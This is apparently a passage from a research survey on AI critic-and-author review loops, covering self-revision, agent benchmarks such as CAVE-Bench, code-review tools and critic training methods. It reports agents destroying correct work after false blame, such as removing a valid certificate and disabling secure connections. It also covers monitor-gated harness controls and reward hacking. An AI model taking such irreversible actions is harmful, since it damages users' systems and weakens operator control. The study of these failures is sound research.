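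The clearest test is GPT-4.1 reviewing its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It changed 21.65% of its answers, and 34% of the new answers were right. Each of these replaced a wrong answer, so together they should have raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. The model must also have replaced right answers with wrong ones on about 9.4% of the questions, which would be 43% of all changes.

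Unreadable answers could account for some of that loss, because Nilayam and colleagues excluded them from the count of changes. But they kept such failures below 6%, and even if every unreadable answer had replaced a correct one, damage would still make up about 16% of changes. If none replaced a correct answer, about 34 of every 100 changes were repairs, 43 were damage and 23 were miscorrections. The main fault in this loop would then be that GPT-4.1 abandoned correct answers, the fault that hardening addresses.

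A high share of bad changes doesn't always lower accuracy, though. When three copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of the initial answers were wrong, so most failed changes just replaced one wrong answer with another. Nilayam and colleagues think that majority voting among the three copies produced much of the gain.

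They also found that some models change their answers much more readily than others. On the same benchmarks, GPT-4.1 changed its answers four to eight times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in debate and in self-review. Debate left GPT-4.1's accuracy about the same on hard mathematics and GPQA, but raised Gemini's by 1.8 and 5.4 points. Switching to a different author model may therefore change how often the author revises its answers, even without any training.

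### What authors do with accurate feedback

Researchers can study the author separately by removing the critic's mistakes. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then showed them their own answers again. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best, but the design is useful because it separates the verdict from the critique.

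At first the models received neither and could simply keep or change their answers. They changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but accuracy stayed about the same because the new answers were rarely better.

Tanveer's author model was nearly five times as likely to change its answer after a valid objection from Flash-Lite as after a false one. The models that Tao and colleagues tested reached similar ratios without a critic. Much of the author model's apparent ability to judge objections may therefore have come from being more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, whatever the critic said. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Testing it would require asking the author model to revise the same drafts without any critique.

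Tao and colleagues then told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. This is equivalent to a critic that catches every error and never objects to a correct answer, but gives no explanations. The models now kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers, but repairs remained uncommon. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 37%, while GPT-4o only matched the guessing rate, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected 17%.

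For the four models other than DeepSeek-R1, the perfect verdict raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.4 points over the first drafts. That gives a rough idea of what better verdicts alone can achieve on this task. Further gains would have to come from critiques that help the author find the right answer, or from an author that can find it with less help.

The pattern was different when the models predicted the star rating that accompanied a film review, a task with less clear-cut answers. Revision moved all five models' predictions further from the true ratings, and most models were hardly more likely to change bad predictions than good ones. This was partly because the instructions asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier rating. When Tao and colleagues told the model to change a rating only if it had identified a specific error, it revised much less and lost less accuracy.

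Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same instructions. When they revised models' answers, they made at least as many helpful changes as harmful ones for nearly every model, even where the model's answers were better than their own first attempts. Models mainly improved answers from weaker sources. On the mathematics questions, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, was broadly effective at revising others' answers.

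*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added explanations to the verdict. Whenever an author model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with the worked solution if there was one, and explained the error. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The author model could then try again up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts. The author models were two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, all from early 2025 or before.

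The explanations helped a great deal on hard problems. With them, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there was eight answers. Still, both gains fit the results from the chemistry system in the previous section, where authors repaired far more errors when the checking program supplied the correct value.

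Even so, every model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models fell short by 15 to 25 points on AIME and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify Claude's remaining failures on four benchmarks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the author's failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to flaws in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with these labels 96% of the time.

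Jiang and colleagues call this failure "resistance", but the label also covers models that can't do the task. In one of their tasks, the models had to multiply numbers under invented rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, and none scored above 20% after ten tries. A model could accept every correction and still get the calculation wrong. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no worse at correcting them, so confidence didn't explain the failures either.

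Repetition was part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 new answers and discarded those the model had given before. This raised accuracy, but not to the level that full use of the feedback would have allowed.

This loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the experiment measures only repairs. Many errors remained even though the critic had far more information than a real one would, so the author limits how much critic training can achieve on its own. Hardening the author against false objections wouldn't raise that limit, because none of these failures involved one.

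### Larger critics and larger revisers

None of these experiments improved each role in turn by a comparable amount. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) did, by replacing a smaller model with a larger one in each role. It used 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. One comparison changed the critic and kept the same draft and reviser. The other changed the reviser and kept the same draft and critique. A model scored the texts out of ten.

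The table gives the extra improvement that the larger model brought, with the model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model that wrote the draft | Larger critic | Larger reviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.06 (8 to 32) | +0.38 (4 to 32) |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 (8 to 32) | +0.31 (8 to 32) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.13 (8 to 70) | +0.56 (3 to 70) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.15 (8 to 70) | +0.32 (8 to 70) |

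The larger reviser helped more than the larger critic in every row. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the increase in size was the same for both roles, and the larger reviser helped two to three times as much as the larger critic. Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B with both critics, and the larger critic added only 0.02.

The larger critics wrote better critiques, at least according to a model that judged the critiques alone, but the smaller Qwen authors followed them less closely. In one case, the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. An 8B critic asked for a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the 8B author mostly complied. A 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, and the author carried out only isolated pieces of it. The judge rated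 the 32B critique higher (9.00 against 8.33) but gave the author 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the 8B critique.

This problem differs from false objections because the 32B critic's advice could be entirely right and still be of little use to this author. Training a critic only to judge drafts correctly wouldn't fix it.

The swap test probably overstates how much the author's use of critiques matters. A larger model writes better prose with or without a critique, and the test has no condition in which the larger reviser worked without one. The size of this effect is visible in a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B as author. On a 100-point scale, revising with no critique raised its score by 0.97 points, and revising with critiques from the much larger gpt-oss-120b raised it by 1.49. About two thirds of the improvement needed no critic. (A critic that Kim and colleagues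 trained for this author did better, as "Training author and critic together" describes.)

Critiques could also make revision less effective. When Kim and colleagues gave the author critiques written for other drafts, its score rose by only 0.55 points, less than with no critique. Writing tasks have no answer key, so it's impossible to tell how many good drafts a bad critique ruined, and the average gain may hide drafts that got worse.

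### Why the studies blame different stages

Most of these experiments could identify problems only in the part of the loop they varied. Tanveer changed the critic but kept the same author, and concluded that what matters most is which answers the critic rejects. Yang and colleagues kept the same model but changed the arrangement, and concluded that the problem was in the path between critic and author. Jiang and colleagues made the feedback nearly perfect, so the remaining failures could be attributed mainly to the author. Kim and colleagues varied both roles and found that the author mattered more, but they used tasks where no draft is simply correct.

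They do agree that a valid objection usually fails to produce a right answer. Even in the best row of the table that compares Tanveer's loops with the pipeline and the discussion, the author repaired fewer than half of the drafts that received a valid objection. Tanveer's self-review loop had 32 failed repairs and three damaged answers. If that loop is typical of hard mathematics, training either model only to prevent damage would not recover most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4.1 on GPQA is the main exception, since damage there probably exceeded repairs. It started with higher accuracy than Tanveer's author, so it had more right answers to damage, and it had no critic to identify which answers to leave alone.

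The studies conflict more directly on whether authors give in too easily. GPT-4.1 seems to have abandoned many correct answers even though it received no specific objection to any of them. In the pipeline, gpt-oss-120b ignored most valid objections to its work, and Claude 3.7 often failed to use feedback based on the answer key. Making authors more resistant to criticism would help GPT-4.1 and could hurt the other two. The difference can't come only from the models, because gpt-oss-120b gave in readily as an author in the discussion. A developer would have to measure how often the author uses feedback in the actual loop before deciding that it needs to be more resistant.

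The grading in the mathematics experiments may also make critics look worse than they are. Tanveer compares only final answers, so a draft that reaches the right number by a bad argument counts as correct, and an objection to the argument counts as false, even though it would be valuable to someone who needs a sound proof. With code and prose, a revision can also fix one part and break another, and none of the measures in these mathematics experiments would record both changes.

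Short problems may also make authors look more resistant than they would be on longer tasks. An author that doubts a critique of a competition answer can work the problem again in a few hundred words. After a long task with many steps, starting again takes much more work, and the author may find it easier to accept the critic's account of what went wrong. "How working agents respond to false criticism" looks at such tasks.

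## How working agents respond to false criticism

Agents are models that use tools to act on files, accounts and running services. An agent that gives in to a false objection can take a website offline or reverse a valid payment, whereas an author that does so on an exam question only gets one answer wrong. Evidence on how agents respond to mistaken criticism comes from benchmarks and usage records. In benchmarks, researchers criticize work they know is correct and watch what the agent does. Usage records cover real comments on real work, but they seldom show whether the comment or the work was right.

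### Correct work, false blame

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in coding, web services, social media, file handling, server operations and finance. Every scored run starts from correct work. In 172 tasks the agent inherits the work, along with notes and a history that support it. In the other 193 it first does the work itself, and Mao and colleagues discard the runs in which it fails. The agent then hears from a colleague, or reads in a file or error log, a false claim that the work caused a later problem. It faces the same decision as an author in a review loop, although the criticism doesn't come from a critic model.

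In one task, the agent looks after a web server with an approved security certificate. An infrastructure lead blames the certificate for a mismatch error and asks the agent to resolve it. The workspace contains the configuration and the ticket that approved it. The fact that would settle the matter is on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open.

In every task, Mao and colleagues made sure the agent couldn't look up the fact that would settle the complaint, because otherwise it would only be debugging. The agent has good reasons to keep the work but can't prove the complaint wrong, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The complaint never names a fix, so any change is the agent's own choice. In the certificate task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even after noting that no replacement existed and that removing it would disable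 secure connections. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

A program measures harm by replaying a fixed list of later events against whatever the agent left behind and calculating the share that fail. For the certificate, the events are 60 attempts to open a secure connection, which all succeed if the certificate is still in place and all fail if it is gone. Harm can also be partial. In a billing task, the program replays 17 sums of money that don't divide evenly and checks that the parts add up to the total. An agent that breaks only the weighted splits fails five of the 17. A harmless rewrite fails none, because the replay tests only what the code does.

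Every draft is correct and every objection is false, so p and f from the arithmetic section both equal 1. The share of runs with damage therefore directly measures d, the chance that a false objection does harm.

### Damage after finding the evidence

Mao and colleagues tested 14 models, released between February and August 2026, in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The models damaged correct work in about 37% of all runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest, 60.06%. The table lists seven of the 14 models. Its third column counts runs in which the agent cited the evidence for its work before changing anything, then damaged the work anyway.

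| Model | Runs with damage | Runs with damage despite citing the evidence | Share of damaging runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 7.4% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 11.5% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 7.0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 3.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 7.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 1.1% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% | 6.8% | 11% |

When the two Claude models did damage, they had usually found the evidence supporting their work first. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Finding the evidence can still help. MiniMax-M2.7 did damage in 19% of the runs in which it made full use of the evidence and in more than 80% of the rest. The strong models find the evidence so often that most of their remaining failures happen after they have found it. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model when Mao and colleagues tested it but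 still did damage in nearly half its runs, which complicates any simple link between capability and safety.

A reward for well-argued replies would miss the Claude models' failures, so anyone training such an author would have to score the state in which it leaves the work.

Harm also varied with the source of the accusation. On a scale of 0 to 100, average harm was 42 when the accusation was in standing project instructions and 38 when a person stated it directly. It was 15 when the agent only saw a misleading symptom, such as an old error log, and 5 when the doubt came from its own notes. A direct accusation did more harm than a tentative "I think this broke something" (38 against 28), but repeating it more forcefully did no more harm than stating it once. Each task combines several such features, so these differences are only a rough guide to the effect of any one of them. A critic's written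 objection is most like a direct accusation, which is near the top of the range.

An author in a review loop has always just finished its draft, so it matters whether agents defend fresh work. Opus 5 damaged 24% of the work it had just completed and 15% of the work it inherited, and Sonnet 5 damaged 18% and 6%. The four weakest models, however, did less damage to fresh work than to inherited work. The fresh and inherited work also involved different tasks, which may explain the difference.

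### Changing the software instead of the model

The program around a model, called a harness, supplies its tools, permissions and memory. Mao and colleagues also ran three of the models in three other harnesses. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27% of runs in Claude Code, 37% in Codex, 40% in Hermes and 43% in OpenCode. It recognized the evidence about equally well in all four, so the additional damage came from acting on the accusation. MiniMax-M3's rate was lower in Hermes (30%) than in Claude Code (42%), and GPT-5.6 Sol's was between 48% and 50% in every harness. Developers therefore can't assume that an author's resistance in one harness will hold in another.

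They also tested three remedies, none of which retrains the model. The first is a written rule that the agent must have new evidence in the workspace that it can check independently before it undoes verified work. The second is a gate in the harness that blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time. The third is the same gate, active only when a monitor finds signs in the transcript that the agent is accepting false blame or disregarding evidence. The table pools results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in all four harnesses.

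| Remedy | Runs that accepted blame | Runs with damage | Average harm (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4 |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6 |
| Gate armed by a monitor | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9 |

The monitored gate cut harm by 74%. The written rule, which costs almost nothing, cut it by 67%.

These effects are large, but the test favors all three remedies. CAVE-Bench contains no valid complaints, so an agent that ignored every complaint would get a perfect harm score. The evidence rule comes close to requiring agents to ignore every complaint, because it accepts only evidence in the workspace, and Mao and colleagues deliberately kept the decisive facts out of the workspace. A valid complaint about a remote service would often have no supporting evidence there either, so the rule would block a needed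 repair. In ordinary use, the monitor would also have to distinguish false confessions from justified ones. Mao and colleagues propose adding justified accusations in future work.

### Writing down claims before the complaint

Bui tested agents with both mistaken and valid criticism, and counts two errors. A false reversal breaks a requirement that the work already met, after mistaken criticism. A missed correction leaves a requirement unmet after valid criticism. The false-reversal rate corresponds to d in the earlier notation, and the rate of successful corrections to g. Two scores combine them:

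balanced accuracy = ((1 − d) + g) / 2

expected cost = (c_break·d + c_miss·(1 − g)) / 2

An agent that never revises has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. Balanced accuracy gives mistaken and valid criticism equal weight, which assumes that half of all criticism is mistaken. If the mistaken share is q, the expected loss is q·c_break·d + (1 − q)·c_miss·(1 − g). Here d is the rate at which the agent breaks good work after mistaken criticism, and g is the rate at which it fixes faults after valid criticism. The loss from breaking good work is c_break, and the loss from leaving a fault is c_miss.

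Bui's remedy, Thinking-in-Bets, also does not change the model's weights. Before the agent sees the next message, it writes a private checklist of the main claims its work depends on, the evidence for each, and the probability that each is true. If a complaint names no specific fault and the relevant claims are at 50% or more, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and revises only if it finds an error. Claims below 50% are open to revision from the start.

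In one coding session, an agent had written a class that handles cookies during login, and the code passed all 153 hidden tests. The simulated user said the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it. The standard agent apologized, rewrote the file and broke three tests. The agent with a checklist had recorded a passing test for this behavior. It left the code alone and asked the user for a failing case.

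The timing of the checklist matters a lot. Five Gemini models each reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 sound and five flawed, and then received mistaken criticism of the sound ones and valid criticism of the flawed ones.

| Condition | False reversals | Valid fixes | Passed after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agent | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Checklist written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
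| Checklist written before the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

Bui attributes this to agents reinterpreting their earlier checks to fit an objection once they have read it. If that is right, a review loop could get some of the benefit of a hardened author by having the author record its reasons before it sees the critique.

A simple instruction to stand firm unless the user offers new evidence may provide much of the checklist's gain. Bui tested both on 476 hard exam questions, half with valid hints and half with mistaken ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced accuracy was 71.6% with neither, 78.8% with the instruction and 79.0% with the checklist. Across the four models tested, the checklist beat the instruction by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The checklist had a clearer advantage on work with many separate requirements, such as code patches.

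The checklist can also lead agents to keep wrong or unfinished work. In a two-step financial task, the smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and over 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. Keeping the first answer cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate from 74% to 42%, and 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 66% to 20%. In coding sessions where all the criticism was mistaken, the checklist reduced needless edits for four of five models, but three of the five finished fewer tasks, apparently because it led agents to keep code they hadn't finished or tested.

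Bui addresses this by writing the checklist only when the agent is unsure of its work. In sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, this raised the share of real bugs that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed from 52% to 74%. Across all four models tested, however, the share of real bugs fixed fell from 56% to 46%, and the share of tasks passed fell from 44% to 36%.

In another session, an agent resisted a vague, false complaint, but then cited it in its next checklist as evidence that the work needed revision. After one more complaint, the agent rewrote the module, which then no longer met five of the six goals it had met before.

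The value of resistance therefore depends on q, the share of criticism that is mistaken. With the rates from the report review, and if both errors are equally bad, the early checklist does more good than harm only when q is above about 9%. Bui and CAVE-Bench both set q by design, CAVE-Bench at 100%, so finding its value in practice requires studying real critics.

### How often real critics are wrong

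*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis in which critics can veto code, charts and final reports. The critics sent work back in 392 of 522 customer sessions. Users accepted the eventual output in 351 of those 392 sessions and rejected it in the other 41. The paper counts all 392 as errors, which gives a base error rate of 75% and a success rate after review of 92.1%.

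Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how many objections were false, because they have no record of whether the code in the 392 original drafts was correct. They suggest that the loop corrects itself, since later attempts converge on approval, but the critic's approval doesn't show that a revision is even as good as the draft. Retries used 38.6% of the computing credits that customers paid for in those sessions, and an unknown share of that went to repairing code that already worked.

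A small side experiment shows why the missing label matters. In five trials, the researchers asked a single model to verify its reconciliation after it had correctly found a $40 discrepancy in a set of invoices. In three of the trials, it switched to a wrong answer. Without the answer key, a log of any of those three would look like a successful correction.

Code review leaves better records because programmers can reply to the comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, wrote on 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers replied to 31,073 comments, accepting 36.4% of those and rejecting 56.3%. They rejected 7,570 saying that the reported problem didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of results, and the developer explained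 that the server controls when the pages run out.

Those 7,570 false alarms are 24% of the comments that drew a reply but only 2.3% of all comments. The true share could be anywhere above 2.3%, because developers may ignore a bad comment or act on a good one without replying. Some labels may also be wrong. GPT-5.1 assigned most of them and was told to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly fitted another category, and developers can be mistaken when they call a comment wrong. Lin and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, so current rates may be better.

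*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three other AI reviewers. Project members marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Whether a comment was resolved is a poor guide to whether it was right. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions by hand. Developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them and called it incorrect in only 67. The share called incorrect was 14% to 16% for all three tools, despite the wide gap in their resolution rates.

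Developers attribute some false comments to missing information. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% pointed to unwritten knowledge about the project and 28% to code or documents outside the change under review. In such cases the critic, like the agents in CAVE-Bench, lacks the fact that would settle the question. Training it to judge better would help less than giving it access to the missing information or teaching it to ask for it.

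A benchmark can measure the false-objection rate directly if its answer labels are correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on programs whose correctness labels researchers had audited. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. The increase matters for review loops because the critic always has to write something for the author to use. Under the original labels, the rates were 41.9% and 60.7%, so most of the apparent false objections came from bad labels. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found a similar problem with patches for real software, where nine of 27 false alarms concerned patches that counted as correct even though they shared a defect with the official fix.

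The audited rates allow a rough estimate of q, the share of objections that are mistaken. With the longer prompt, the reviewers accepted only 0.8% of the wrong programs, so their recall was about 99%. About 19% of such a critic's objections are mistaken if 60% of an author's first drafts are correct, and about 59% if 90% are correct. Both figures are well above the 9% at which Bui's checklist starts to help on reports. The CodeRabbit records give only a lower bound of 2.3%, so they don't show whether a deployed reviewer is above or below that threshold.

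## Training the critic alone

In the previous section's audited test, AI reviewers rejected 16% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts. A developer can try to lower that figure by training only the critic. But a critic has to both judge whether a draft is right and write feedback that helps the author fix it, and training can improve one without the other.

### Learning from human ratings

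To train CriticGPT, an early trained critic, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rate several critiques of the altered code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A second model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

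The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real errors but contained more false claims and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. Raising the bonus increased both the real bugs caught and the false ones reported. The training data may have contributed to the false alarms, since most of the code contained an inserted bug and the critic was seldom trained on a draft it should have approved.

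### Rewarding the critic for the author's revision

Later methods judge a critique by the author's next attempt instead of by human ratings, so nobody has to define a good critique. A frozen author writes a draft, the critic writes several critiques of it, and the author revises the draft once for each critique. A program checks the revisions, and training makes the critic more likely to write the critiques that led to correct revisions.

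Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called CTRL. The author and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, and the critic was then trained in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A program runs each draft against its tests and gives the model a hint based on the result. If the draft passes, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails every test, the hint is to suggest starting over. If it fails only some, the hint is a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model writes a critique that doesn't mention the hint, and is then fine-tuned to write such critiques without a hint.

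The second stage uses GRPO. The critic writes eight critiques of each draft and earns a reward of 1 for each critique whose revision passes all the tests and 0 for the rest. It learns nothing from a draft if all eight revisions fail, even if some critiques identified the bug, or if the author keeps a correct program whatever the critic writes. The reward therefore discourages false objections only when they cause a revision to fail. A critic trained with Tanveer's author, which resisted most false objections, would seldom have lost reward for making them.

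Xie and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all problems, so we can split CTRL's advantage over the untrained critic into differences in repairs and in damage.

| Benchmark | First drafts correct | After untrained critic | After CTRL | Points from more repairs | Points from less damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests (hard competition problems) | 7.88% | 8.36% | 11.76% | +2.43 | +0.97 |
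| LiveCodeBench (recent problems) | 30.54% | 32.14% | 33.21% | +0.89 | +0.18 |
| MBPP+ (basic programming) | 77.83% | 77.83% | 78.84% | −1.06 | +2.06 |

On CodeContests, where few drafts were correct, about 70% of the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one came from extra repairs. On MBPP+, where most drafts were already correct, the trained critic led to fewer repairs, and all of its advantage came from breaking fewer correct drafts.

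The untrained critic's reviews broke 23% of the correct CodeContests programs. The first stage of training raised this to 38%, which cancelled the benefit of extra repairs and left accuracy at 8.36%. Reinforcement learning then cut the share of broken programs to 11% and raised repairs by a third. GPT-4o, a stronger general model at the time, produced slightly more repairs than CTRL when it served as critic (4.85% of problems against 4.73%). But it also broke more than twice as many correct programs (2.06% of problems against 0.85%), so CTRL finished about a percentage point ahead.

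After five rounds, CTRL reached 16.24% on CodeContests and did no more damage than after one round, while the untrained critic's damage grew from 1.82% to 2.42% of problems.

The critic also helped GPT-4o as an author, though less consistently. On CodeContests, one round raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL raised it from 32.32% to 33.39%, but the same critic before training had raised it to 35.36%. Training against a different author had made the critic less useful to GPT-4o on that benchmark.

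### How outcome rewards distort verdicts

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how this kind of training affects a critic's verdicts. They tried three rewards based on the author's two attempts, in preliminary experiments on grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model.

| Reward | Wrong draft repaired | Correct draft kept | Correct draft damaged | Wrong draft still wrong |
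| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction bonus | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic encouraged the author to leave its answers alone, so damage fell but repairs hardly rose. The correction bonus made the critic push for changes, so repairs rose but damage didn't fall much. Each reward made the critic's verdicts better on one kind of draft, correct or wrong, and worse on the other.

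The first two rewards fail in the same way because they are nearly the same. For any given draft, they differ only by a constant that the critic can't affect. Both add one point for a repair and subtract one for damage, whereas the correction bonus subtracts only 0.2 for damage.

The invented loop from the arithmetic section shows how this could produce both faults. In that loop, acting on an objection helps on average only if the draft is more than 56% likely to be wrong. The first two rewards give the critic the same threshold for objecting, but the correction bonus lowers it to 20%. Xi and colleagues' author model got about 34% of the word problems wrong. A critic that couldn't tell good drafts from bad would therefore do best to approve everything under the first two rewards and object to everything under the correction bonus.

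The first two rewards set a sensible goal because they use the threshold that maximizes final accuracy. But they give the critic little feedback on its verdicts. The critic gets no reward for a correct verdict if the author then revises badly, and no penalty for a wrong verdict if the author ignores it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its critic reviewed answers from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when its reward depended directly on its verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing a judge model of the right verdict.

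### Verdicts first, then advice

Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, trains the two skills in order. In stage I, the critic earns 1 for a right verdict on the draft and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the author's revision. In stage II, it earns the reward for a correct final answer plus a weighted reward for a right verdict. A penalty for drifting too far from the stage I model helps the critic keep what it learned about judging.

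The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as both author and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. Verdict accuracy is the share of drafts that the critic classifies correctly. Retroformer is an earlier outcome-reward method. The CTRL row shows results from Xi and colleagues' application of CTRL to mathematics.

| Critic | Final accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.74% | – |
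| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| Retroformer | 52.34% | 68.03% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% |

Compared with CTRL, Critique-RL made about half as many wrong verdicts and raised final accuracy by 4.5 points. On the grade-school problems its lead was 6.4 points, but on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it was only 0.8. (Xi and colleagues also compared Critique-RL with training the author, which "Experiments that compare the two choices directly" covers.)

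They tested the parts of the method separately with the 3B model on MATH.

| Training | Final accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, with nothing in stage II to preserve verdicts | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both, then both again | 51.0% | 86.5% |

Some of these gaps may be noise. Xi and colleagues also ran stage II with the improvement reward in place of final correctness. The two rewards should have the same effect on average, but the swap lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. A difference of a point or two between designs is therefore weak evidence that one is better, particularly on AQuA.

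Xi and colleagues plot damage and repairs over the course of training. During stage II, repairs rose while damage fell, which none of the three outcome rewards achieved alone.

Before freezing the author, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow critiques, using 12,000 example revisions. This training probably helps the author make better use of good critiques, but it may also make the author more likely to follow bad ones. Better verdicts should therefore help it more than they would help an author less responsive to critiques.

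Stronger authors gained less from the 7B critic. With Qwen2.5-72B as author, the critic correctly judged 89.2% of drafts on 500 MATH problems but raised accuracy only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### Rewarding better revisions without an answer key

Dialogue and summaries have no answer key, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model instead. In its method, RCO, the author writes five revisions after each critique. The judge compares each revision with the draft twice, swapping their order the second time, and gives the revision 1 if it is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. The critique's reward is the average score.

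Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques, a method similar to CriticGPT's but without human raters. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, with Llama-3-8B as the critic and several Llama models as authors.

| Condition | Grade-school problems | MATH | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First drafts | 42.1% | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| Revision without a critic | 54.4% | 22.9% | 36.5% |
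| Untrained critic | 58.1% | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 60.8% | 21.9% | 39.6% |
| RCO | 71.0% | 32.3% | 40.3% |

The second row is a control that Xi and colleagues' main experiments lack. Letting the author try again without a critic produced about 40% of the total gain on each set of mathematics problems. RCO added more than 9 points beyond that on MATH and more than 16 on the grade-school problems.

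People's opinions of a critique poorly predicted how much it improved the revision. Human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to those of the untrained Llama-3-70B by 50.5 percentage points, but to those of the critic trained on preferences by only 8.5. When they compared the resulting revisions, RCO's margin over both was about 20 points. Evaluators seem to like thorough critiques, while authors do better with specific steps to follow.

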